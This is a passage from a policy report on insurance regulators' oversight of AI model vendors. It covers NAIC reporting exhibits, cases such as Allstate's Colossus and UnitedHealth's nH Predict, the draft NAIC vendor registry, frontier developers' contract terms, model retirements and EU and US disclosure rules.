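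Some of the proposed edits would have removed much of what examiners need to know about vendors. The ACLI draft cut the question on AI that outside professionals use. Its count of AI systems also excluded algorithms that do not make autonomous decisions. An insurer could then have left out a roof score that its underwriters consult before deciding on each renewal.

The NAIC partly accommodated the insurers. In version 5.0, insurers can submit an existing inventory in place of Exhibit A, and regulators may accept earlier answers that are still current. The counts focus on direct effects on consumers and material financial effects. But the NAIC kept Exhibit D and continued to count models that suggest decisions to people.

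### Records that show oversight working

A well-written answer to Exhibit B may describe controls that have never changed a decision. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency that specialises in insurers, discussed this problem with the NAIC working group in August 2026. According to the minutes, he said that two companies can have the same policy but very different governance in practice. His presentation gave examiners a practical way to judge insurers' answers, though it did not change how AM Best rates insurers.

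He suggested looking for evidence in four areas. The table applies them to the roof score.

| Area | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A list of model names | A list showing which decisions the score affects and how far it can act without a person |
| Monitoring | A monthly accuracy chart | A record that the insurer stopped using the score for shaded roofs when accuracy fell |
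| Human oversight | A policy that underwriters review each case | A file in which an underwriter overruled the score and renewed the policy |
| Vendor controls | A contract clause requiring notice of updates | A record that the insurer noticed an update, tested it and returned to the earlier version |

One good example does not show that a control usually works, because the insurer can choose the example. The examiner should also ask how often reviewers overrule the score. If underwriters review 3,000 proposed non-renewals and 5% are plainly wrong, they should overrule about 150. If they overrule none, they are probably accepting whatever the software produces. Imsirovic said reviewers need enough information, time and authority to question a result.

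Regulators may find such records scarce. When Ommen asked whether insurers were putting their procedures in writing, Imsirovic replied that he mostly heard about them in conversation and had seen little documentation. When he asked insurers about governance, their most consistent answer was that a human was in the loop.

Examiners will need different evidence for AI agents, which can take a series of actions without a person approving each one. For an agent that pays claims, Imsirovic would want tests of its permissions, a log of its actions and a way to stop it and reverse what it has done. He thought most insurers were still in early pilots of agents. But he cited research by the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England, which found that the number of servers able to make payments for agents had grown from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year.

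He also warned that approving a model may not be the same as approving how a company uses it. In tests by the institute, AI models did 59% better at simulated cyberattacks, with no retraining, when researchers raised their computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text a model processes). An insurer could likewise report the same model version in Exhibit C for two years while giving the model more tools and wider permissions. An examiner who checked only the version number would miss the change.

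### Allstate and Colossus

Regulators were examining insurers' use of vendor software whose workings were secret well before the Model Bulletin. In the 1990s Allstate began using Colossus, a program from Computer Sciences Corporation. An adjuster enters details of a claimant's injury and treatment, and the program suggests a settlement range. Each insurer "tunes" the program to its own past claims, so two insurers can get different ranges for the same injury.

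Critics alleged that insurers used tuning to underpay people. Suppose an insurer has 90 past claims that settled for an average of $10,000 and 10 that went to court and cost an average of $60,000. The overall average is $15,000. If the insurer leaves out the court cases when it tunes the program, the average falls by a third, to $10,000. A reviewer who had the vendor's code but not the insurer's list of past claims could not find this omission.

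In January 2008 Florida's insurance commissioner suspended Allstate's right to sell new policies in the state because the company had not handed over documents on its claims practices. An appeal court upheld the suspension, and that April Allstate published about 150,000 pages, including work by the consulting firm McKinsey on redesigning how Allstate handled claims.

A separate multistate examination of Allstate's use of Colossus ended in a settlement in October 2010. Regulators found inconsistencies in how the company managed and tuned the program across the country, but they did not find that the company had systematically underpaid claimants. Allstate agreed to pay $10 million to the participating states, strengthen management oversight and auditing, follow a set method for choosing the claims used in tuning, and tell claimants that it might use the software.

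The settlement changed how Allstate, a large insurer, used Colossus, but it came more than a decade after Allstate adopted the purchased tool. The payment was about 0.03% of Allstate's revenue that year. The agreement bound only Allstate, so it did not require the vendor to change Colossus or other insurers to change how they tuned it.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

In November 2023 the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a model that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that UnitedHealth used the model's predictions to cut off payment for nursing-home care, overriding the patients' doctors. UnitedHealth says the model is a guide to the care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions.

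The model's developer, naviHealth, was an outside vendor until UnitedHealth's Optum division bought it in 2020. UnitedHealth would presumably have to describe it in Exhibit C as a third party that it owns. For Humana, a competitor that patients have sued over the same model, naviHealth would be an unaffiliated third party.

The best-known allegation in the UnitedHealth complaint is that the model has an error rate above 90%. The plaintiffs base this on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, but they say only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If UnitedHealth denied 100,000 requests, 200 patients appealed and 180 won, the appeals would establish 180 wrong denials. The error rate for all 100,000 could be anywhere from 0.18% to nearly 100%, because nobody reviewed the other 99,800. A court-ordered review of a random sample of all denials would give a far better estimate.

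In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the plaintiffs continue with claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had stated in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the coverage decisions, so the court could consider whether the company kept that promise without deciding whether each patient needed care. The plaintiffs can use the surviving claims to seek internal records on how staff used the model. The judge did not decide whether the allegations are true, and no court appears to have ruled on them since.

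Much of what the public knows came from other sources. The health news outlet STAT reported in 2023, based on internal documents and former employees' accounts, that managers wanted patients' stays to be within 3% of the model's prediction, and later within 1%. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the report is right, staff had very little room for their own judgement, regardless of the written policy on human review.

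A US Senate subcommittee also obtained internal records from UnitedHealth and two competitors. Its October 2024 report found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The rate rose while naviHealth was taking over more of these reviews, but this does not establish that the model caused the increase.

State examiners could not easily have uncovered the same facts, because the patients had Medicare Advantage plans. Private insurers run these plans under mainly federal rules, and states' authority over them is largely limited to licensing and solvency.

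### Huskey v. State Farm

Two Black homeowners in Illinois, Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn, sued State Farm in December 2022 in a case that could reveal more about vendors' fraud tools. They allege that State Farm's automated claims screening causes Black policyholders to face more scrutiny and delay than white ones, violating the Fair Housing Act. State Farm denies discriminating.

The plaintiffs did not have the model, its outputs or State Farm's claims data. They relied on a survey of about 800 State Farm customers in the Midwest, in which Black homeowners were 39% more likely than white homeowners to report having to submit extra paperwork. The survey recorded what customers remembered about their claims, and it cannot show whether software caused the difference or whether the two groups had similar damage.

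In September 2023 a federal judge dismissed two of the housing claims but allowed one to proceed, which alleged that the screening had a discriminatory effect. He had to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true, so the ruling was not a finding against State Farm. It allowed the plaintiffs to request evidence they lacked, such as claims records, fraud referrals and documents about the software. With those records, they could compare how often the software flagged similar claims from Black and white homeowners. Little of that evidence appears to have become public, and the court does not seem to have decided whether the screening was discriminatory.

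### Late answers about few companies

Examiners and plaintiffs can get material that few insurers could obtain by contract. An examiner can read an underwriter's files and ask why nobody acted on a warning. Plaintiffs can question employees under oath and subpoena documents from a vendor they have no contract with. They could ask the roof vendor for emails about errors on shaded roofs, which the vendor would probably leave out of a validation report.

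Examinations and lawsuits usually begin after the model has affected customers. State laws generally require a financial examination at least once every five years. If the roof vendor retrained its software every three months, it could release 20 versions between two scheduled examinations. Departments tend to open market conduct examinations when complaints or data suggest a problem. Someone has to suspect the model before a lawsuit can begin, and the owner of a shaded house may never learn that software scored the roof.

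Findings from examinations and lawsuits may also stay private. Departments usually keep examination papers confidential, courts often issue orders protecting trade secrets, and companies can settle before a trial, so another insurer using the same roof software might never hear about the fault.

### The missing enforcement cases

No state appears to have publicly penalised an insurer specifically for weak oversight of an AI vendor. The Allstate settlement comes closest, but it concerned how Allstate tuned and managed the program, and it predates the Model Bulletin by 13 years.

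The lack of cases is poor evidence that insurers oversee vendors well. The bulletin is guidance, so a department would normally have to cite a rating, claims or trade-practice law instead. The public order might not mention the vendor. Some cases may also end privately. In Exhibit C, the NAIC asks insurers about informal agreements and voluntary compliance plans concerning a model, as well as fines and formal orders, so examiners may learn of cases that the public cannot see.

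Outside insurance, the Federal Trade Commission accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023 of using vendors' facial-recognition software that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. The agency alleged that Rite Aid had neither tested the software's accuracy nor asked about it before using the software, although one vendor's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed to a settlement that barred it from using facial recognition for security in its stores for five years. A state could make a similar case against an insurer that relied on an untested roof score, if it could show that the insurer's failure to check the score led to unlawful decisions.

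## The proposed registry of vendors

A penalty against one insurer leaves the vendor free to sell the same faulty score to other insurers. State regulators have therefore been drafting a registry, which the NAIC would run, that would let them question vendors directly. The latest published draft, from July 2026, covers only pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance, which includes home and car policies. Registration would be voluntary, but a state could stop insurers from using a model if its vendor withheld information.

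### From compulsory registration to a voluntary registry

Officials from Colorado, Florida, Iowa, Pennsylvania and Vermont wrote the first draft, the NAIC's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2025), which a working group released on 9 December. The draft applied to all lines of insurance and would have required vendors to register before insurers could use their data or models in any function with "direct consumer impact", such as pricing, underwriting, claims, marketing or fraud detection. Regulators would first have had to approve the vendor's governance, meaning its procedures for building, testing and changing models. The draft did not settle which regulators would do this.

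The working group received 23 letters, many opposing compulsory registration, and held a hearing on 26 February 2026. On 23 March it agreed to start with pricing and underwriting and to build a registry focused on governance, according to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026). Jason Lapham, the Colorado official who chairs the group, later explained that vendors' models are common and consequential in these two areas and that states already have experience reviewing them. The registry may later extend to other functions, but until then it would not cover claims tools like Colossus, State Farm's fraud screening or nH Predict.

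| | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Required before insurers use the product | Voluntary |
| Insurance covered | All lines | Property and casualty |
| Uses covered | All functions with direct consumer impact | Pricing and underwriting |
| Where vendors register | State department or national database | NAIC registry shared by the states |
| Approval of the vendor's governance | Required | No approval step |
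| Filing of purchased models | When a state asks for it | Required, by the insurer or the vendor |
| If the vendor withholds information | State may disallow the model | State may disallow the model |

The July draft received 11 letters and a second hearing on 12 August. Two days later Lapham said he hoped a revised version would be ready for adoption at the Fall National Meeting, according to the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026). The NAIC calendar lists a working group meeting on 16 November but no result, so it is unclear whether the group has revised or adopted the draft.

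### How the July design would work

For the roof vendor, the NAIC draft would involve five steps:

1. The vendor registers once. It names its owners and responsible officers, describes the model's purpose, inputs, limitations, performance and validation, and documents the quality and origin of its data. The registry also shows which insurers have bought the score.
2. It promises to answer regulators' questions within set times, which the draft does not specify. Regulators can ask for bias test results, change logs and other details.
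3. When an insurer uses the score, the regulator receives the model in the insurer's own filing or in a separate one from the vendor, whichever the regulator requests.
4. Every year the vendor updates its documents. A senior leader with technical expertise attests that its governance works and that its products comply with insurance law in every state where insurers use them.
5. The vendor reports material changes to the model or data, including any decision to withdraw the model.

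The list of customers could be one of the registry's most useful parts. If an examiner found that the roof score failed for roofs under trees at one insurer, the list would show which other insurers use it. But the draft has no procedure for warning them. When a Maryland official asked in July whether a state could see the concerns other states had raised with a vendor, Lapham said he was not sure the draft covered this.

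Registration would not mean that anyone had tested the roof score. At the July meeting, a lawyer asked whether the NAIC would judge the quality of a vendor's documents or only check that the vendor had submitted them, and Lapham said the group had not decided. He agreed with another participant that the draft describes a repository of information more than an active review. AHIP, the health insurers' trade group, suggested in February that insurers be able to use approved vendors "without further review". The July draft rejects this, so the hypothetical insurer would still have to test the score on its own houses.

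### Attestations and material changes

The December draft asked for an attestation from "a senior officer". Wanchin Chou, a Connecticut regulator, objected in February that a chief executive might not have the expertise to sign one, but a chief actuary or chief data scientist would. The July draft adds a requirement for technical expertise.

The content of the attestation is more contentious. The roof vendor can know whether it follows its own testing procedures, but not whether every insurer uses the score legally. Julie Lederer, an actuary at Missouri's insurance department, asked in January whether vendors always know how insurers use their models. In August, Bryan Rehor of ZestyAI, the property-score vendor, told the NAIC working group that a vendor may have no control over whether an insurer uses its model legally. He thought vendors could attest that the product they license is compliant.

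Chou replied that vendors have many more staff than regulators and should take responsibility for what they develop, though he accepted that insurers have their own responsibility. A narrower attestation could satisfy both. The roof vendor could name the uses it had tested, such as choosing houses for inspection, and attest only to those. An insurer that used the score to refuse renewals would then know the attestation did not cover that use.

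The draft also doesn't define "material". Sam Kloese, who reviews models at the NAIC, asked in January whether a "model refresh", in which the vendor retrains a model on new data but keeps the same variables, counts as material. He wrote that insurers generally file every refresh, while some vendors are unsure whether they have to. The consulting firm Milliman asked whether refreshes could be exempt.

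That exemption could leave a serious change unreported. In the earlier example, retraining reduced the roof software's accuracy under trees from 80% to 75%, and the vendor could have retrained it without adding or removing a variable. Regulators would probably learn more if the duty depended on how many scores changed, as in the sample contract clause.

### Why a voluntary scheme could have force

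Any vendor whose data or model an insurer uses in pricing or underwriting would have to provide the information that regulators request, whether or not it had registered. If the vendor failed to do so, a state could prohibit all insurers from using the product for property and casualty policies sold there.

Suppose 12 of the roof vendor's 50 customers sell only in one state, and each pays the vendor $300,000 a year. An insurer that asks for the training data and threatens to leave puts $300,000 of the vendor's annual revenue at risk, while a ban in that state would put $3.6 million at risk. Small insurers that could not get audit rights by contract would benefit, because the vendor could lose all 12 customers if it refused the regulator's request.

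Some evidence suggests that the threat of a ban works. According to NAIC meeting materials from 2025, Colorado drafted a bulletin that would have barred insurers from using a large third party. The company then supplied the missing information, and the state dropped the bulletin. This is only one case, and a company with less business in the state might have refused.

A ban would also hurt insurers that had done nothing wrong. They would have to replace the roof score and perhaps file new prices. A regulator might hesitate to ban a product that most home insurers in the state used. Rehor asked for a materiality threshold, written notice and time to correct the problem before any ban. The July draft contains none of these, so a state could in principle ban a score because the vendor missed a deadline by a day.

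Vendors have less incentive to register than to answer regulators' questions. At the July meeting a participant asked why vendors would enrol, and Lapham said the push would probably come from insurers that saw an advantage in it. An unregistered roof vendor would presumably avoid the annual attestation and the change notices, and could wait for a regulator to ask about its model. If many vendors did this, regulators could still investigate the products they knew about, but they could not use the registry to find the rest.

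### Whether states have power over vendors

Several commenters doubted that insurance departments could regulate vendors. ACLI, the life insurers' trade group, wrote in *Third-Party Regulatory Framework Exposure* (2026) that it knew of nothing in any insurance code that allowed a registration regime for vendors. New Hampshire's insurance department also thought registration would probably require new legislation or rules. It preferred guidelines, because it could already review vendors' models through insurers, and it feared that registering vendors might make insurers seem less responsible for their products.

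State laws on model vendors differ widely. In Virginia, a vendor can file its model directly only if it is licensed as a rate service organisation. Otherwise the insurer must obtain the whole model and file it. Arizona recently created a category for data and model vendors, according to a representative of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC). LexisNexis wrote that regulators in several states read their laws as barring vendors from filing or sharing documents with them directly, and it asked the NAIC to propose uniform statutory language.

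ZestyAI, which has a rating-organisation licence or its equivalent in nearly every state, asked whether these licences could count towards registration. Under the July draft, the registry would show which type of registration applies in each state, but the draft does not say that an existing licence is enough.

Voluntary registration avoids part of the problem, since a state needs no power to compel a vendor that chooses to register. A ban on a model would apply to insurers, which states do regulate. NAMIC's February letter quotes a Nebraska law on policies whose rates need prior approval. If an insurer fails to provide required information within 90 days, the state can treat its rate filing as withdrawn, and the insurer cannot use it. A Nebraska regulator could use this law to block a price based on an undocumented roof score without regulating the vendor. It is less clear that every state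 could ban a model for all insurers at once, or stop them from using it in underwriting decisions that are not part of a rate filing. The NAIC draft cites no statute for either power.

NAMIC argued that such laws made a new framework unnecessary. In August its representative said its members had not reported trouble getting information from vendors. This seems to conflict with what small life insurers told regulators in 2023, although NAMIC's members sell property and casualty policies and may have more bargaining power with their vendors. Mary Block, a Vermont regulator, replied that the project had begun because insurers and vendors complained about the lack of a uniform system. Chou asked NAMIC to list the specific duties it considered duplicates.

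### Secrecy laws

The NAIC is not subject to open-records laws, but states are. Under the July draft, if a vendor marks information as confidential, the NAIC would share it only with states that have legal authority to keep it secret. Some states may lack that authority. Lederer wrote that it was unclear whether any Missouri law would let her department keep vendors' information confidential.

If the roof vendor marked its documents as confidential, Missouri's regulator might therefore be unable to read them in the registry. The regulator could still ask the vendor for them directly, and the vendor would have to either hand them over and risk publication or refuse and risk a ban. Rehor proposed that the filing duties not apply in a state until its law protects vendors as fully as insurers. This would remove the dilemma, but the regulator in a state that never changed its law might never see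 the model.

Milliman argued that vendors need even stronger protection than insurers, because a vendor's most valuable asset is usually its intellectual property, while an insurer whose pricing model leaks can still sell insurance and invest its assets. It also warned that regulators might hire a vendor's competitors as outside consultants to review its model.

The NAIC's own security matters too, because the registry would hold documents from many vendors in one place. At the August committee meeting, Florida's insurance commissioner, Michael Yaworsky, said the NAIC had suffered a cybersecurity event several weeks earlier. He asked for a security review of a different planned system, a portal through which insurers would report cyberattacks.

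### Small vendors and the risk of departures

The American InsurTech Council, which represents insurers and technology start-ups, objected that small vendors, unlike large ones, could not absorb the fixed costs of registration. It proposed exempting vendors that serve only a few insurers, perhaps five to ten, or that earn less than a quarter of their revenue from insurance. The National Alliance of Life Companies warned that start-ups would move to other industries, leaving its small and mid-sized members with fewer vendors and higher prices.

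The burden depends heavily on the registry's design. Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of Verisk, used the 800 or so start-ups at a 2025 insurance technology conference as a rough count of vendors. If each had to register separately in 54 states and other jurisdictions, they would make more than 43,000 registrations, compared with about 800 under the single registry in the July draft. Each vendor would still have to prepare its documents and answer questions from individual states.

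A group of consumer representatives to the NAIC opposed any exemption for small companies. They argued that early regulation encourages start-ups to adopt good design and governance, which leads to better products and less harm to consumers. One of them, Eric Ellsworth, told the NAIC working group in February that a light but compulsory registration would resemble the forms vendors already fill in for new clients. The comparison is fair for names and contact details, but under the July draft vendors would also submit validation results and an attestation about the law in every state.

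The American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA) predicted many vendors would be unwilling or unable to comply, and the few specialists that remained would charge more. Peter Kochenburger, another consumer advocate, questioned how the framework would stifle innovation and said regulators should prioritize preserving their ability to protect consumers. Doug Ommen, Iowa's insurance commissioner, hoped registration would help small insurers rely on outside models.

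APCIA did not name any vendor that planned to leave. ZestyAI, ISO and LexisNexis supported a single national system but wanted changes to its scope or secrecy rules. These companies earn much of their revenue from insurers. The prediction that vendors would leave is more plausible for a company that earns little from insurers and might not know that it has insurance customers.

Commenters also disagreed about companies that only pass on government records. ISO wanted to exempt them and gave driving records as an example. Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator, described a vendor that supplied insurers with records of traffic violations from several states. Some insurers used the records without understanding which violations Nevada law let them charge for. Accurate government data could therefore lead to an illegal price, and the July draft does not exempt such data.

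### The request to exempt general-purpose models

AHIP asked in February for an exemption for providers of general-purpose models, which are not built specifically for insurance, and named OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. It argued that these providers would probably refuse to register and that health insurers would then lose access to widely used technology. APCIA also thought the vendors with the most advanced models were unlikely to register under rules for one industry. It reported that some members wanted the framework limited to predictive models created for insurance.

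Microsoft made the fullest case for an exemption. It argued that a model's risk depends on its use, which the insurer controls. An insurer might use the same language model to draft an advertisement and to recommend whether to accept an applicant, and the provider may not know about either use. Microsoft's Azure Foundry service offers more than 11,000 models, and an insurer may also get a model inside another company's software, so the model's developer may not know that the customer is an insurer.

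Microsoft also called the plan impractical, estimating that US insurers use at least 36,000 to 80,000 AI models. The estimate overstates the work of registering vendors, because it counts each insurer's models separately and many insurers buy from the same company. Microsoft further objected that no financial regulator anywhere requires model providers to register or supervises them directly on this scale.

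As an alternative, Microsoft suggested that insurers keep their own registers of vendors and high-risk uses. Their contracts would give both the insurer and its regulator the right to examine the vendor, which Microsoft says it already grants in financial services. Providers would also publish documents about their models' limitations and safeguards, but not the parameters or full training data. Regulators could then examine a provider under its customers' contracts, without any new law. However, this relies on contract terms that small insurers have struggled to get, and each regulator would still need to find out which insurers use the model.

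Microsoft's argument about use is strong for attestations. OpenAI could not honestly attest that a home insurer's renewal decisions are legal if it has never seen them. The argument is weaker for information about the model itself, because the developer knows what data it used and when it changed the model, whatever the insurer does with the output.

The consumer representatives wanted every vendor that does business with an insurer to register, whatever the use, and insurers to tell vendors about this duty. State reviews would still cover only uses that directly affect consumers. A provider could supply a contact name and a summary of its products without knowing how an insurer uses its model. But this would not help if the provider refused, as AHIP and APCIA expected.

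Health insurers disagreed about where regulators should focus. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association asked the NAIC to define "model" as AI systems, including large language models, that produce original output or recommendations influencing insurance decisions. It wanted to leave out traditional statistical methods, which it considered easier to explain and less likely to change. Its definition would make some uses of ChatGPT or Gemini a main focus of the framework, while AHIP would exempt the companies that provide them.

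The July draft does not mention general-purpose models. It defines a pricing model as one built to develop rates, premiums or rating factors, so ChatGPT would not normally qualify. But its definition of pricing data includes the output of other companies' models, and Lapham confirmed in July that this covers chains of models. The developer of a general-purpose model might therefore count as a data vendor if the model's output fed into an insurer's prices.

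Suppose the roof vendor pays such a developer $200,000 a year for a model that lists the damage visible in each photograph, and calculates its score from that list. A regulator asks what images the developer used to train the model. The roof vendor does not know, and the developer will not say. If the state bans the score, most of the penalty falls on the roof vendor, which cannot answer the question. It loses the $3.6 million from its 12 customers there, while the developer loses at most $200,000.

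This is the gap in vendors' documentation that APCIA had warned about. Exempting the developer would not close it, because the regulator could still ask the roof vendor the same question. A more workable rule would require the vendor to identify the general-purpose model and version it uses, and to retest the finished score whenever that version changes. The vendor could do this without knowing the developer's secrets, if the developer told it about the change.

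## Buying general-purpose models from frontier developers

Most companies that build on general-purpose models know little about how those models were made, like the roof vendor that could not say how its supplier trained a model. A few companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable models and sell access to customers in every industry, mostly on standard terms. The largest include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An insurer often uses their models through two other companies, and some information and rights are lost at each step.

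### From the developer to the claims desk

Suppose the home insurer pays a software vendor $100,000 a year for a tool that summarizes each claim file (adjuster's notes, repair estimates and letters) on one page. A claims handler bases the payment decision on the summary. The vendor wrote the prompt, the standing instructions that tell the model what to include. A frontier developer trained the model, and the vendor rents it through a cloud host such as Amazon Bedrock.

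| What the insurer might want | Who has it | How far it gets |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Anyone, since the developer publishes it | Reaches the insurer, but describes the model and not the tool |
| Sources of the training data | Developer | Rarely gets out, except as a general summary |
| Security audit report | Developer's direct customers | Stops there if the developer marks it confidential |
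| The prompt, and the tools the model can use | Software vendor | Stops at the vendor unless its contract with the insurer requires disclosure |
| Error rates on claim files | Software vendor, if it has measured them | Same |
| Notice that the model will retire | Whoever holds the account | The vendor may pass it on late or not at all |
| Right to audit | Insurer, if it negotiated one | Covers the vendor, but not the host or developer |
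| Cover for copyright claims | Developer's direct customers | May lapse when the vendor combines the model with its own product |

Some of these losses follow from the developers' contracts. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement*, a customer could request OpenAI's latest security audit reports once a year. But the reports were confidential, and the customer could share them only with its own affiliates, staff, contractors and agents, so a software vendor could not simply forward them to an insurer.

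Suppliers pass restrictions on to their customers more easily than rights. IPsoft, a software vendor, passes on developers' usage policies and limits the use of its AI features for automated decisions that significantly affect individuals. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers must warn users not to rely on factual statements in the output without checking them independently. A claims handler who reads only the summary goes against that warning. Customers must also answer Anthropic's reasonable questions about how they use the service, but the terms don't require Anthropic to answer questions from a customer's regulator.

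### What the standard terms offer

The three developers offer business customers broadly similar terms. OpenAI's entries on liability and testing come from the May 2025 agreement. According to ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, a newer agreement took effect on 1 January 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual liability cap | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
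| Indemnity for the customer | Intellectual-property claims | Intellectual-property claims | Intellectual-property claims |
| Limits on testing | No reverse engineering or training of competing models | Same, and no extracting data by unapproved means | No reverse engineering |
| Notice before a model retires | At least 60 days | Normally at least six months | Varies, with new access blocked a month before |

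Anthropic provides its output "as is" and does not promise that it is accurate. OpenAI's 2025 agreement went slightly further and warranted that the service would match its documentation in all material respects. Neither term would help the hypothetical insurer if the tool left an important letter out of a summary. Anthropic also makes customers responsible for complying with the laws that govern their use of the service, which for an insurer include the rules on settling claims.

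The indemnities cover lawsuits such as a publisher's claim that the model copied its text, but not a homeowner's claim that the insurer paid too little for a damaged roof. Google Cloud's *Generative AI Indemnified Services* lists generally available versions of Gemini as covered, and the indemnity applies to claims about both Google's training data and the model's output. Even for copyright, a vendor's protection may be limited. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude output that a customer has modified or used in combination with other companies' products, which a claims tool does routinely. Anthropic has a similar exclusion. In Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*, Google's indemnity does not cover free use of its services, or output that a customer uses after receiving notice of an infringement claim.

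Suppose a faulty model causes the insurer and the vendor's 29 other customers to underpay claims by $1 million each. The vendor pays the developer $300,000 a year for all 30 customers. Together the insurers lose $30 million, but the vendor can recover at most $300,000, or 1%, from the developer. It might get nothing, because Anthropic and OpenAI generally exclude indirect losses.

Customers get some useful terms. Anthropic's terms bar it from training its models on what business customers submit, and OpenAI's 2025 agreement ruled this out unless the customer agreed. Most of the AI vendor contracts in TermScout's sample give customers less protection on this point. Large customers may also be able to negotiate. Microsoft told the NAIC that it already grants audit rights in financial services, so a vendor that rents a model through Microsoft may get better terms than one that buys directly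 from the developer.

Repeatedly submitting test files and recording the answers is ordinary use of the service, so the terms probably allow it. Training a surrogate model to imitate the answers is riskier, because a developer could regard it as reverse engineering or as building a competing model. A vendor that plans to use surrogates should get written permission.

### System cards and transparency scores

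All three developers publish system cards or model cards for their major models, reporting results on public benchmarks and on safety tests, such as whether the model will help with a cyberattack. Anthropic's and OpenAI's cards have often been very long, while Google's have usually been shorter and accompanied by separate reports. An insurer can learn from these documents what the developer worried about, but not how often the summary tool will omit a contractor's second estimate, because the developer did not test the vendor's prompt on the insurer's files.

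The cards also leave out basic facts about how developers built the models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose the size of a model or the source of its data. The average score in the December 2025 edition was 41, down 17 points from 2024, although the researchers had made several indicators harder to meet. IBM scored 95. According to Aigazine, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35.

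Google and OpenAI scored no points on basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Most developers also scored poorly on training data. The share of companies that agreed to submit a transparency report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, and the researchers had to compile Anthropic's themselves. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored considerably better than the rest, so commercial customers may have some influence over what developers disclose.

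The index counts disclosures but does not check whether they are true or whether the model performs well. A vendor that chose IBM's model for its score of 95 would still have to find out whether the model summarises claims well.

### When a developer retires a model

An insurer that has tested its summary tool may have to repeat the tests within about a year. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, as retired on 30 November 2026, 61 days after Anthropic announced its retirement. Requests to a retired model fail, so the vendor has to switch to another model before that date.

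OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. It gave six months for GPT-5, which shuts down on 11 December 2026. But it gave only three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, and a user complained on OpenAI's customer forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". Google Cloud usually sets a retirement date when it releases a stable model, although in May 2026 it had not announced one for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

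The cloud host can change a model's retirement date. Amazon Bedrock sets its own schedule for Claude models. In March 2026, an answer on Microsoft Learn (2026) gave 5 February 2027 as GPT-5's retirement date on Microsoft's service, eight weeks after OpenAI's own date. Other hosts give less time. DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy* gives customers 14 days' notice, though DigitalOcean may adjust this for Anthropic and OpenAI models to fit the developer's schedule.

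Suppose the developer gives 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and the vendor takes 45 days to rewrite its prompt for the new model and check the results. The insurer then has 15 days to run its own tests, if the vendor passes on the notice at once. The insurer's contract should require the vendor to forward a retirement notice within a few days and give the insurer early access to the new version.

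The insurer should also keep its test files and results in its own systems. OpenAI's tool for storing and running such tests is due to shut down on 30 November 2026, and OpenAI has told customers to move to another product.

### Laws that require disclosure

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on what developers of general-purpose models must tell companies that build on them. Article 53 requires developers to give these companies enough information to understand a model's capabilities and limitations. An annex lists the minimum, including the model's intended tasks, its architecture and number of parameters, the size of input it accepts, and the type and origin of its training data. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026 and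 can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. The code includes a model documentation form, which marks each item as being for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. A software vendor therefore sees only part of the completed form. The vendor can ask for more if it needs the information to use the model properly, and a signatory should normally answer within 14 days.

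This duty has two large gaps for the claims tool. First, the documents are owed only to companies that build AI systems, so the software vendor can get them but an insurer that merely uses the tool cannot. A US vendor with no European business may not be able to insist on them either. Second, the annex does not require error rates or the results of bias tests, which the insurer needs most.

The AI Act gives insurers more information about high-risk systems, because providers must supply instructions that cover accuracy and known limitations. In insurance, the high-risk list covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, but not home insurance or claims summaries. EU negotiators agreed in 2026 to postpone these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, so even a life insurer cannot yet rely on them.

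In December 2025 the White House budget office told US federal agencies what to obtain when they buy a language model, including an acceptable use policy, a model or system card, guidance for users and a way to report bad output. These rules carry out an executive order on political neutrality and truthfulness, and they discourage agencies from demanding a model's parameters. They do not require developers to report how accurate a model is on a particular task. An insurer has no rights under the rules, but it could still ask its vendor for the same documents, which the developer must already have prepared if it sells to the government.

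California has required developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data since January 2026. According to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*, the summaries must cover the sources and types of data and whether they include personal information, and developers must update them after substantial changes. The insurer can read these summaries, but it could not tell from a mention of "public websites" whether the model was trained on claim files like its own.

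### Detecting a swapped or altered model

A customer that pays for a named model has little assurance that every answer comes from that model. The company hosting the model could save money by sending some requests to a cheaper one, or by compressing the model so it needs less computing power. Changes can also be accidental. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's systems degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone traced the problem. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

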